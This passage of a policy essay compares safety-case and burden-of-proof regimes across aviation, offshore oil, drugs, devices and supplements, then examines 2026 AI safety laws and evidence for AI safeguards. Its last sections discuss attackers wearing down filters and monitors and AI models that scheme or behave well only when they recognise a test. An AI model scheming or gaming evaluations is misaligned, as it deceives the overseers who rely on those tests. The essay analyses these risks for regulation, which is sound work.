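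They disagree most sharply about the accident record. Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had "much higher accident rates". Wilkinson objects that she gives no source and that the North Sea figures do not support her claim. But his figures begin in the late 1990s, several years after safety cases became compulsory, so they can't show whether accidents fell when the law changed. Even if Leveson's comparison were accurate, it would not settle much. Offshore drilling is dangerous, and Britain required safety cases there because of a disaster, so a high accident rate could be the reason for the safety cases rather than their result.

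Both agree that there is little rigorous evidence about whether safety cases work. Wilkinson quotes a 2003 literature review that found good support for the view that safety cases help companies identify and control hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so thoroughly before writing one. The review found mixed opinions about whether safety cases improved the general attitude to safety.

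### Making the proof harder to pass

An independent reviewer is the obvious remedy, but the reviewer needs enough time and knowledge to find the mistakes and must be able to hold up approval without suffering for it. Tim Kelly, a specialist in safety cases at the University of York whose advice the Military Aviation Authority passes on, warns that organizations often train people to write safety cases and forget to train anyone to criticize them. The Nimrod had an independent adviser, which signed off on the safety case without reading it. Boeing's representatives had the knowledge to find mistakes, but many feared the consequences of raising them.

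A second proposal is to have someone argue that the system is unsafe. Haddon-Cave complained that safety cases argue that an aircraft is safe instead of examining why it might not be. The assurance specialists Bloomfield and Rushby have developed a method in which reviewers record each specific doubt as a "defeater", and the people who wrote the safety case must answer it or change the case. An engineer whose job was to argue that MCAS would crash the aircraft would probably have started with a broken sensor, then asked what else the pilots would see and hear. Such a review costs little compared with redesigning an airliner, but a company can make it useless by choosing a timid critic.

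Operators can also check the assumptions against what happens in service. In 2006 the NTSB recommended an industry procedure for this, in which a company decides in advance what to monitor, looks for worrying events, assesses the risk and acts on it. This works best for small failures that happen often. One year of maintenance records would have been enough to disprove the Nimrod's figure for fuel leaks.

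A warning sign is much less help when it is a crash, and even then someone has to draw the right conclusion from it. On 7 November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered a change to the MAX's flight manual. The new text described the effects of a false sensor reading and told pilots to cut off power to the tail mechanism and leave it off. The Ethiopian Airlines crew apparently cut off the power, but the nose was already too far down, and they had to keep pulling hard on the controls to stay level. The flight data suggest that the power was back on about half a minute before the crash, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more. The FAA had learned from the first crash that pilots might not respond as Boeing had assumed, yet it let the MAX keep flying with a remedy that still depended on their response.

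## Why some disasters shifted the burden of proof and others did not

Piper Alpha led to a law that made British oil companies show their platforms were safe enough to run, and thalidomide helped bring about one that made American drug companies show their medicines worked. But a terrible disaster doesn't always lead to such a law. Americans have also died because of an oil rig, a contraceptive device and a sleeping aid sold as a dietary supplement, and the rules that followed required much less proof.

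### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out. The explosion killed 11 people on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, and the blowout caused the largest oil spill in American history. William Reilly, who co-chaired the national commission on the disaster, urged the United States to adopt safety cases like those in the North Sea, according to Offshore Engineer's *Safety case may be in store for US*. An Interior Department official told reporters that the government had committed to considering the idea and integrating it into its regulations.

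That official appears in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. looks to British model to improve offshore drilling safety* (2010). In the same article, Robin Pitblado of the risk management firm Det Norske Veritas credited safety cases with cutting major leaks off Britain by a factor of ten in a decade. A fall that large is unlikely to be luck, but equipment and reporting may also have changed over those years, and Pitblado's firm may have had a commercial interest in promoting safety cases.

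The government instead required every offshore operator to have a *safety and environmental management system*, or SEMS. The Interior Department defines this as "a comprehensive system to reduce human error and organizational failure" (Hunter and McQueen-Borden, *From Santa Barbara to Macondo to SEMS*). The operator must write down how it will analyze hazards, train workers and handle changes to equipment, then follow this program and have it audited. Weaver (2014), in *The Role of the Regulator*, points out that SEMS and the safety case are both meant to make each company responsible for finding and minimizing its major hazards. The main difference is that the government does not have to accept a SEMS program before the operator starts work.

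The stated goal of the SEMS rule is that everyone on board complies with the operator's own procedures. If Piper Alpha's procedures had told the crew to leave the fire pumps on manual whenever divers were in the sea, a crew that did so would have met that goal. A safety case would also have had to show that people could survive a fire with the pumps on manual.

The government chose SEMS partly because the rule was ready. According to the *SEMS Fact Sheet* from BOEMRE, the agency then in charge of offshore drilling, the agency had proposed the rule before the explosion, and the rule made a voluntary industry practice compulsory. *Organizational responses of transnational private regulators after major accidents* describes how regulators tried and failed to introduce something similar from 1991 to 2009, against strong opposition from the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main association.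 The disaster ended that dispute, but the rule that resulted did not require a safety case.

Another obstacle was that the regulator lacked staff who could judge safety cases. The National Academies' *Advancing Understanding of Offshore Oil and Gas Systemic Risk* (2023) found that the regulator would need far more technical expertise, and inspections lasting several days rather than a day or less. Wilkinson, the former British regulator, thought offshore regulators in Britain and Australia had higher status and better pay than American ones, at least in the past.

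The National Academies also found that the United States already had something close to a safety case for part of the industry. Companies planning to produce oil in deep water must get approval for a Deepwater Operations Plan, and the committee judged that this requirement had worked well. But Macondo was an exploration well, which these plans do not normally cover. The regulator can require SEMS only of operators, but contractors do at least 80% of the work offshore. The committee thought safety had improved since 2010, but that the industry's data were too poor to measure its overall risk.

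### Medical devices

The 1938 act let companies sell new medical devices without the evidence of safety that it required for new drugs. By the 1960s devices were becoming more complicated, and the FDA persuaded courts that some of them were legally drugs. It then treated contact lenses, pregnancy tests and bone cement as drugs too. In 1970 a government study group proposed a separate law for devices, with more review before sale for newer or more dangerous ones.

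The Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, went on sale late that year. By 1975 there were reports of at least 16 deaths and 25 miscarriages, along with many infections. In 1976 Congress passed the Medical Device Amendments, which divided devices into three classes by risk and required evidence of safety and effectiveness before sale only for the riskiest, Class III. It made sense to treat devices less uniformly than drugs, since a clinical trial of a new bandage would usually waste money.

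The weakness came from how Congress treated devices already on sale. The Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) explains the dilemma. Taking every existing Class III device off the market until its maker produced evidence would have deprived patients of treatment. Leaving those devices on sale while keeping out similar new ones would have given the makers of the existing devices a monopoly and a reason to delay the review. So Congress allowed a new device onto the market if its maker notified the FDA, under section 510(k) of the act, that the device was "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. Congress meant this to be temporary for Class III devices.

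The 510(k) process became the normal way to bring a device to market. In the 2013 fiscal year, the FDA cleared 2,895 devices through 510(k) and gave full premarket approval to 44, according to the lawyer Jeffrey Shapiro. Even a device with new technology can usually take this route. In 2005–07, about 15% of the 510(k) decisions on Class II and III devices concerned devices with new technology, and the FDA found 99.5% of those devices equivalent to an older one.

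A maker can compare its device with one that itself got in by comparison with an earlier device, and so on back to 1976. Nobody had systematically checked whether the devices at the start of these chains were safe or effective. Small differences can also add up. Suppose that each new device fails 5% more often than the one before, which is too little for a reviewer to notice. After ten generations, the failure rate has risen by a factor of

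1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63

Since 1990 the FDA has been able to ask for clinical evidence when new technology raises doubts about a device. But the Institute of Medicine concluded that the 510(k) process could not become a real test of safety and effectiveness as long as the standard was similarity to an earlier device, and it recommended replacing the process. The Institute did not think there was a public-health crisis. Long use in hospitals gave some confidence in the older devices, but the records of harm were too poor to support a firm conclusion either way. Congress has kept the 510(k) process.

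### Dietary supplements

In 1989 a painful disease of the muscles and blood sickened more than 1,500 Americans and killed over 30. Nearly all of them had taken L-tryptophan, a supplement many people took to help them sleep. Investigators traced most of the cases to one Japanese manufacturer and suspected that its product was contaminated. The FDA then proposed stricter control of supplements in general, and sellers and many of their customers lobbied Congress against the proposal.

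Under the Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994, a company can sell a supplement without showing that it works, and usually without giving the FDA any evidence that it is safe. For most new ingredients, the seller must send the FDA safety information 75 days before marketing the product, but does not need approval. To remove a supplement as unsafe, the government has to prove its case, much as it did for medicines under the 1906 Pure Food and Drug Act. In 1997, the FDA proposed limits on ephedra, a stimulant in weight-loss pills, but it did not ban ephedra until 2004, after many reports of heart attacks, strokes and deaths.

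### Why disasters lead to reform

*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Carpenter and Sin, 2007) discusses a common explanation of new regulation, the "tragedy narrative", in which a dramatic event shows people what an unregulated market can do, they become angry, and politicians respond with new rules. A rival explanation, capture theory, is that companies obtain regulation that suits them, for example because it keeps out competitors.

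The 1938 drug law, which Carpenter and Sin study, supports the tragedy narrative in one important way, because the elixir deaths changed what the law required as well as helping it to pass. Cavers, in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, recalls helping to draft the original bill in 1933. The drafters did not propose a licensing system, which Cavers thought Congress would never have passed and which might have been beyond the science of the time. According to the Institute of Medicine, the bill still had no review of drugs before sale until after the elixir deaths, when Congress added one for new drugs.

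But the timing of the elixir disaster helped the bill. Ballentine notes that by 1937 most of the arguments over it were settled, although Congress had stalled. Cavers thought the affected industries did not use their full power against the bill, because defeating it outright would have damaged their reputation with customers. They expected some law to pass and tried to keep it weak.

How much public anger mattered is less clear. The FDA's *Part II 1938 Food, Drug, Cosmetic Act* credits an outcry over the deaths with pushing the bill through. Cavers, writing a few months after the bill passed, thought it "never became the object of widespread public attention" and that few people knew there was a new law. Both may be right, since people can be angry about deaths without following a bill.

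The political scientist John Kingdon offered a more general explanation in the 1980s. Problems, proposals and political moods usually develop separately. A proposal can wait for years until somebody connects it to a problem that people have suddenly noticed, at a time when politicians are willing to act. Kefauver's drug bill is one example, because his staff used thalidomide to revive it, and the SEMS rule is another.

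Thomas Birkland calls such disasters *focusing events*, meaning sudden, harmful and unexpected events that the public and politicians learn about at the same time. In Birkland (2019), *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, he argues that they often quickly produce many competing explanations, each attached to somebody's favorite solution, rather than making the causes of a problem clearer, as he used to think. For example, Congress passed the Patriot Act long before the official inquiry into the September 2001 attacks reported, and conservatives had wanted many of the act's provisions for years.

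This helps explain why deaths alone do not determine what kind of law follows. Campaigners against untested supplements could cite the tryptophan deaths, but defenders of supplements could blame one bad manufacturer. Even the nuclear industry could present the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island as a success, because the backup systems had prevented visible damage. Oil companies could not do this with the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* tanker spill along the Alaskan coast, because the public had seen pictures of the oiled birds.

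Birkland also argues that attention fades quickly, so opponents of reform can often win by waiting. Piper Alpha was an exception, because the government accepted all of Cullen's recommendations even though he took more than two years to report.

### Six conditions compared

These theories and the earlier history suggest six conditions that might help shift the burden of proof. The ratings below describe the situation when lawmakers, regulators or companies acted, before the new requirement took effect. Many are matters of judgment.

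| Case | Visible deaths or injuries | Proposal for proof already drafted | Body competent to judge | Usable test method | Power to keep product off the market | Firms that gain from proof | Was proof required afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boilers, Massachusetts, after 1905 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes, through fixed rules |
| Medicines, 1938 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes, of safety |
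| Medicines, 1962 | Mostly abroad | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes, of effect |
| Aircraft systems, 1960s | No | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| US nuclear plants, after 1979 | No | Unclear | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes, to other operators |
| British offshore oil, after 1988 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| US offshore oil, after 2010 | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | No |
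| Medical devices, 1976 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Only for the riskiest |
| Dietary supplements, 1994 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

In all six successes, a body was at least partly competent to judge the evidence, and a method was at least partly able to produce it. These conditions may well be necessary, but they do not explain the failures, where both were also present. The FDA, for example, could have judged trials of supplements as it judged trials of drugs. Competence can also follow a reform, as it did when HSE hired most of its offshore staff after Piper Alpha.

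Visible deaths preceded all three failures to shift the burden of proof, but there were none at Three Mile Island, and regulators adopted failure rates for aircraft systems because of new technology. This comparison slightly understates the evidence that tragedies lead to reform, because historians seldom study industries that had neither a disaster nor a reform.

Regulators who could already keep a product off the market before a disaster were not much more likely to shift the burden of proof after it. The Interior Department had that power, since it halted deepwater drilling for several months in 2010, but it still chose the weaker rule. The table describes the situation before each disaster because afterwards, by definition, regulators have this power in every case where the burden shifted.

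No large group of firms stood to gain from a proof requirement in any of the three failures, but the same was true of medicines. Cavers thought that in 1938 even the companies most likely to profit from higher standards worried more about the burden of meeting them. The industry also fought the 1962 bill. Aircraft makers and nuclear operators had more to gain, and their industries changed without a disaster that killed people. Support from industry may therefore substitute for public pressure.

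The requirements in a waiting proposal seem to matter more than whether a proposal existed. Kefauver's bill already required makers to show that their drugs worked, and Burgoyne's committee had already recommended goal-setting rules for British platforms. By contrast, the rule waiting in Washington in 2010 required a management system, and the 1970 plan for devices reserved the strictest review for the most dangerous ones. The exception is the 1938 law, which gained its most important requirement only after the elixir disaster.

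### What nine cases can establish

Nobody chose these nine cases at random, and it is easy to find a pattern in a table this small. Suppose that none of the six conditions has any effect, but that each is present in 80% of all cases, independently of the others. The chance that a particular condition is present in all six successes is

0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26

and the chance that at least one of the six conditions is present in all of them is

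1 − (1 − 0.26)⁶ ≈ 0.84

So a condition present in every success could easily be irrelevant. The cases are not fully independent either, since the drug law of 1962 built on that of 1938 and the device law drew on both. Birkland admits that scholars who study industries prone to disaster may be choosing their cases by outcome. Knowing whether a reform succeeded also makes it hard to rate the regulator's competence fairly. A better study would list every disaster above a certain size and have people rate the conditions without knowing what happened next.

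Until somebody does that, close comparisons are probably more informative than the whole table. Medicines and supplements had the same regulator, and controlled trials could test both. But a drug company with a patent can earn back the cost of a trial, while a company that pays to test a common vitamin also helps every competitor that sells it. Millions of people were also already taking supplements, and many saw the FDA as a threat to something they valued. These differences explain the 1994 law better than any shortage of evidence that supplements could kill.

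## What AI developers must show as of December 2026

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest frontier AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but none requires evidence that the measures in it are effective. The United States regulates dietary supplements in much the same way, in that sellers must not lie about their products but do not have to show that they work. The European Union comes closer to requiring evidence that AI safety measures are effective, though a developer there can still release a model before anyone has accepted that evidence.

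### From promises to laws

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. Both companies promised to test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and to apply stronger safety measures as those abilities grew. Each company wrote its own rules, judged whether it had kept them, and could change them when it liked.

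State legislators started from this practice. In the findings of *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the New York State Senate acknowledges that the major developers had already made published frameworks an industry best practice, but criticizes some developers for not disclosing enough. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus that developers should be required to publish and implement such frameworks. After Deepwater Horizon, American offshore regulators similarly made the oil industry's voluntary management system compulsory.

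### California

California acted first. It adopted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to *The new frontier*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The law's main duties fall on large frontier developers, which the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* defines as those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, so it must both state its safety measures and follow them. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten matters, two of which concern whether the measures work: reviewing the "adequacy of mitigations" before deciding to release a model, and using outsiders to assess "the effectiveness of mitigations". But the developer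 only has to describe its approach. One that planned to use outsiders very sparingly could apparently comply by describing that plan.

When the company releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results, and how much outsiders were involved. No official has to accept the summary before the release.

The ban on false statements may be more useful. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, unless the statement was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". This is stricter than the rule that protected the seller of Banbar, the useless diabetes treatment, because sincere belief alone is not a defense. A company that said its filter worked when its own tests showed otherwise would be breaking the law. But a company that had never tested its filter could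 stay within the law by saying only that it had one.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Even the smallest company with these duties earns that much in less than a day:

8,760 hours a year ÷ 500 ≈ 17.5 hours

The law also punishes a developer that breaks its own framework, so a developer can reduce its risk of punishment by promising less. Stelling and colleagues had already found many commitments too vague for outsiders to judge. Public criticism may push developers to promise more, since everyone can now compare the frameworks.

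A somewhat stronger earlier version of the bill would have made developers describe their testing procedures "in specific detail" and hire an independent auditor every year from 2030, according to the legislative summaries in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). Legislators removed both requirements, though the auditor would have checked only whether the company had substantially followed its own protocol.

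*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, defends the approach of California's SB 53. They argue that acting too early could entrench bad rules, while waiting could leave people unprotected. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence that later laws can use. The law lets companies design their own risk management, and public bodies verify the companies' claims about the risks and about how well their practices work. This is a reasonable plan for a first law, but the section of the code that sets out developers' duties gives no official the power to order a test of a safety measure or to reject a framework. If companies do not have to produce evidence that their safety measures work, officials may have little to verify.

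### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act into law in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, which they did by March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. A developer's framework must cover the same ten matters as in California, but must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them, which is a little harder to satisfy with generalities. A new office in the state's financial regulator will be able to add reporting requirements, and could perhaps use them to make developers publish their evidence.

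Under the act, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. This resembles premarket approval, but the contents the act lists for the statement are names, addresses, owners and contacts. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. For violations of the act's main duties, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Before the amendment, those limits were $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

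On 6 July 2026, Illinois's governor signed what the law firm Wilson Sonsini describes as the first US state AI law to require independent audits. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to publish and follow a framework from 1 January 2028. They must also pay for a yearly "independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section". The auditor must have expertise in the safety of frontier models and gets access to unredacted documents. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result, although the developer chooses the auditor. The maximum penalties are the same as New York's.

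These sensible protections should make it harder for a developer to ignore its own framework. But the auditor reports only on whether the developer has "substantially complied", so what the audit can check depends on what the developer wrote. If the developer promised to release a model only after a test shows that a filter stops 99% of harmful requests, the auditor can ask for the test, but a promise of "appropriate safeguards" lets the auditor confirm little more than that some safeguards exist.

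In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws for the American Enterprise Institute, John Bailey argues that compulsory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. He is probably right about prescriptive rules. A state that specified exactly how a filter must work would soon be enforcing an obsolete design. But a goal-setting rule like Britain's offshore one avoids this problem, because it lets a legislature ask for proof that safety measures work without telling developers what to build.

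### The European code

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, meaning serious, large-scale harms. In July 2025, the EU published a code of practice, which the European Commission describes as a voluntary way for these companies to demonstrate compliance with the act. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), the code's safety chapter covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the threshold in the New York and Illinois laws.

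The code's wording differs from that of the American laws. Companies that sign the code promise, in Commitment 5, "appropriate safety mitigations along the entire model lifecycle" in order "to ensure the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable". In Commitment 4, they promise to set criteria for acceptable risk, judge the model against them, and decide on that basis whether to go ahead. The safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security (2025)*, adds that signatories "recognise the importance of continuously assessing" whether their measures are effective.

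This is a goal-setting rule that requires an argument about outcomes. The law firm Kennedys explains in *Transparency, copyright, security* that a provider must be able to demonstrate why the risks are acceptable, given the measures against each one. According to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the provider must also send a Safety and Security Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, before putting the model on the market.

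The code falls short of the North Sea system because the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and does not need to wait for the AI Office to accept its report. Its closest precedent is the report that British chemical plants had to send HSE from 1984 onward.

Under the AI Act, however, the Commission can act through its AI Office to require a provider to add safety measures or withdraw a model. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine providers that breach the act up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in New York.

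| | State its measures? | Follow them? | Show that they work? | Who judges | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary frameworks, from 2023 | By choice | By choice | No | The developer | None |
| California, from January 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | A court, if the attorney general sues | $1 million per violation |
| New York, from January 2027 | Yes, in detail | Yes | No | A court, if the attorney general sues | $1 million, then $3 million |
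| Illinois, from January 2028 | Yes | Yes | No | An auditor the developer hires, then a court | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU code and AI Act | Yes | Yes | Partly, by justifying the remaining risk | The Commission | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

California may soon require more. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations that the state, rather than the companies, should set minimum standards. Under these proposals, developers would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and use, and the state could order them to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. Newsom has already signed a bill that sets up a framework for independent organizations to assess AI models and another that creates a state register of AI auditors. California is therefore preparing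 people to judge the evidence before requiring any, whereas HSE hired most of its offshore experts in a hurry after Piper Alpha.

### Moonshot's missing cyberattack material

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, supplied an unusually clear example of what a developer could give a regulator that asked for proof. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

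Moonshot deserves credit for publishing a number that shows how limited the effect was, since many developers only state that they have filtered their data. The result also has the main thing that the FDA's 1970 regulation demanded, a comparison with and without the treatment. But the same result can look large or small:

- The score fell by about a tenth.
- The share of tasks the model failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19%.
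- The measure took away 9.5 of the 57.5 points by which the model would otherwise have beaten its predecessor, or about 17%.

What matters is how much harder a real attack becomes, and the test score does not settle that. Suppose that an attack has five steps, each as difficult as a typical task on the test, and that the attacker gets one try at each. The chance of completing all five is

without the measure: 0.905⁵ ≈ 0.61

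with the measure: 0.81⁵ ≈ 0.35

so the measure prevents over 40% of the attacks that would have succeeded. Now suppose that the attacker can try each step three times, and that the tries are independent. The chances become

without the measure: (1 − 0.095³)⁵ ≈ 0.996

with the measure: (1 − 0.19³)⁵ ≈ 0.97

and the measure hardly matters. The previous model would succeed less than 1% of the time in the first case and about 17% in the second, so on either assumption the new model is far more dangerous than the old one, even with the measure.

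The test score is a surrogate endpoint, like tumor shrinkage in a cancer drug trial. For the score to count as proof, Moonshot would have to show that it predicts success in real attacks. Moonshot would also have to state in advance what level of risk it considered acceptable, and someone else would have to agree to that level. Aircraft makers have such a limit for catastrophic failures, but there is no equivalent for hacking by AI.

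Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) reports that Moonshot publicly released the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) on 4 November. Other people can now modify the model, and Moonshot cannot recall their copies. A safety case for it would therefore have to cover modified versions too, but the 81% describes only the original.

### A trial with 153 novices

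*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) came closer to measuring real harm. The researchers ran a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory to test whether help from mid-2025 AI models would make them better at practical biology. The help made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of tasks.

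This is much better evidence than a written test of the model's knowledge, because a novice may understand an answer and still fail to do the work in a laboratory. But a trial of this size can easily miss an important effect. If the two groups were equal in size and AI truly doubled the completion rate from 10% to 20%, the trial would have only about a 40% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The result makes a very large effect on novices unlikely but does not rule out a moderate one, and it has little bearing on people who already have laboratory skills.

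The trial also tested the danger rather than a safety measure. A similar trial could test a measure if it had three groups, all working on harmless tasks that need the same skills as dangerous ones:

1. people with ordinary internet access;
2. people who also have an AI model with its safety measures on;
3. people who have the same model with the measures off.

The filters would have to treat the harmless tasks as if they were dangerous, and people in the second group would need to be free to keep trying after a refusal, as a real attacker would. Suppose that 10% of the first group finish, 12% of the second and 30% of the third. The unprotected model adds 20 percentage points and the protected one adds 2, so the measures have removed

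(30 − 12) ÷ (30 − 10) = 0.9

or 90% of the help. A regulator could understand that figure and set a minimum for it.

The third group is essential. Without it, a developer who found that the protected model gave novices no help could not tell whether the filter had worked or the model would have been useless to them anyway. If the models in Hong and colleagues' trial really gave novices no help, a trial of safety measures on those models could not have shown whether the measures worked.

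Such a trial would need nearly 1,700 people, about 560 in each of three groups, to have an 80% chance of showing that the protected model adds less than 5 percentage points to the share of people who finish. This assumes that the model really adds nothing and that 10% of people finish in both of the first two groups. That size is ordinary for a drug trial, and a company with $500 million in revenue could afford it. Time may be the harder problem, because a developer that releases a new model every few months will not want to wait for that many novices to finish their laboratory work.

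### Safety cases for AI

A trial can support one claim, but a developer also has to explain why that claim, together with others, makes the whole system safe enough. Researchers began proposing in 2024, in papers by Clymer and colleagues and by Buhl and colleagues, that AI developers set out this explanation in a safety case. Britain's AI Security Institute started a research program on safety cases the same year, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their frameworks.

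Most of the early examples rely on one of two arguments. The first, an *inability* argument, is that the model could not cause the harm even if someone wanted it to. The second, a *control* argument, is that the measures around the model would prevent the harm even if the model tried to cause it. Inability is easier to show, since the developer only needs tests that the model fails, but models pass more of those tests as they improve. The developer of a model that scores 81% could not make an inability argument about hacking, and would have to show that its safety measures work.

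Three assurance researchers at the University of York, where much of the established work on safety cases comes from, criticize these proposals in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). They point out that AI researchers justify using safety cases by citing the record of safety cases in industries such as nuclear power. If AI researchers leave out the methods those industries use, they lose that justification.

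Feakins and colleagues' main criticism is that most AI safety case proposals concentrate on the decision to release a finished model, whereas a conventional safety case begins when engineers start designing a system and continues until they scrap it. They note that an aircraft engine is safe to use because of the decisions engineers made while developing it, and that tests are only one part of the argument. For AI, developers would have to explain choices such as what went into the training data, and keep looking for problems after release.

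Feakins and colleagues also find faults in particular examples. One published safety case cites test results for its claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" but doesn't explain why those results would justify the claim. Another proposal counts only harms that reach thousands of deaths or billions of dollars. The researchers ask whether a model trained toward the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when the expected damage is that high, and who decides.

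Feakins and colleagues suggest starting with a list of hazards. If a model could help someone make a weapon, the developer would first try to remove that hazard, though they think the training data is too vast to do so completely. The developer would then train the model to refuse dangerous requests and add further safeguards. Finally, it would record the remaining risk, and a named person or organization would have to accept that risk or pay for more protection. Moonshot's data removal is an attempt to remove the hazard, and the score of 81% shows how much of it can be left for the later steps to address.

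Much of this is persuasive, especially the demand for an argument connecting the evidence to the claim. The comparison with engines is less persuasive, because engineers can calculate from a blade's shape and material roughly how much force will break it, while no AI developer can calculate from the training data what a model will do. AI researchers may rely on tests of the finished model because those are the best evidence they have. Feakins and colleagues partly concede this, since they expect many of the quantitative methods of conventional assurance to work poorly on such unpredictable systems. They also accept that AI has no established industry standards that a developer could use to derive its safety requirements.

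Other critics doubt that developers should write safety cases at all. Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Feakins and colleagues discuss, worries that writing one distorts people's thinking and would prefer developers to concentrate on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues object that a developer needs only one convincing case and can then stop testing. Feakins and colleagues reply that conventional safety cases require people to collect evidence throughout a system's life, and that no safety engineer thinks testing ends at release. Feakins and colleagues are right about how safety cases are meant to work, but the Nimrod's safety case was the sort of document these critics fear, and it came from an industry with decades of experience.

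### Adversaries, new models and rare harms

A boiler inspector does not have to worry that steam will study the relief valve and look for a way round it. People who want to misuse an AI model do look for ways round its safeguards, so a success rate from a test can fall quickly once real attackers start work. Persistence alone makes a large difference. Suppose that a filter stops 999 of every 1,000 harmful requests, and that requests succeed or fail independently. Someone who makes 1,000 of them has a chance of

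1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

of getting at least one answer. If the developer reliably cuts people off after ten harmful requests, the chance falls to about 1%. The developer should therefore test the whole arrangement, since the filter's own success rate is only one part of it.

Other industries measure protection against intelligent opponents. Underwriters Laboratories, which listed the Omega sprinkler heads, rates some safes by how many minutes they resist skilled people with tools. An AI developer could similarly report that a team with specified skills failed to get dangerous help from its model in a specified number of hours. A safety case could then claim protection only up to that level of effort. The evidence would weaken as attackers learned more, so the developer would have to repeat the test, just as boilers must be reinspected.

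Developers also release new models so often that published test results may not cover the latest ones. Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025 and published in February 2026, after developers had released newer ones. Drug companies don't have this problem because they sell the same pill they tested. The state laws do require a new report for a "substantially modified" model, but each developer decides what counts as substantial and explains in its framework how it decides. Boeing made a similar decision when it gave MCAS more power but kept the old hazard grade.

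Developers can reuse some of the evidence for a filter that runs separately from the model, provided that they check whether the new model's answers are harder to filter. They can run quick automated tests on each release and an occasional large trial to find out whether those tests still predict what people can do. The danger is that each model will be accepted because it resembles the last, a problem the Institute of Medicine found with medical devices. A regulator could reduce this danger by requiring a full trial after a fixed time or a large rise in ability.

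The worst harms are also too rare to measure by counting incidents. The New York and Illinois laws define a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. By the 3/n rule that applies to aircraft, a million uses without a catastrophe would only rule out a rate above about three in a million. A model with hundreds of millions of users could cause a catastrophe even if its rate were well below that.

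Aircraft makers deal with this by testing parts and combining the results, and AI developers can do the same. Suppose that a filter misses 1 harmful request in 100, and that a separate monitor also misses 1 in 100. If they fail independently, both will miss

1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 10,000

But both may have learned from similar data and share the same blind spots. If the monitor misses a fifth of the requests that got past the filter, the real figure is

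1/100 × 1/5 = 1 in 500

which is 20 times worse. AI developers have an advantage over aircraft makers here, because they can measure shared failures directly. A developer can send 50,000 test requests through both systems and count the roughly 100 that neither stops. This tells the developer how the measures perform on its test requests. It still has to argue that real attackers would ask for similar things, and that is where adversaries make the estimate uncertain again.

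### Models that recognize a test

Everything so far assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. Products don't always do so. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognized an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI model might learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it.

This could undermine some otherwise impressive results. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a testing organization, on *scheming*, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developer did not intend. A new training method cut it from over 10% of test cases to under 1%. Now imagine a method that did nothing except teach the model to recognize nine tests in ten and behave well in those. A model that schemed 10% of the time would then appear to scheme in

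0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01

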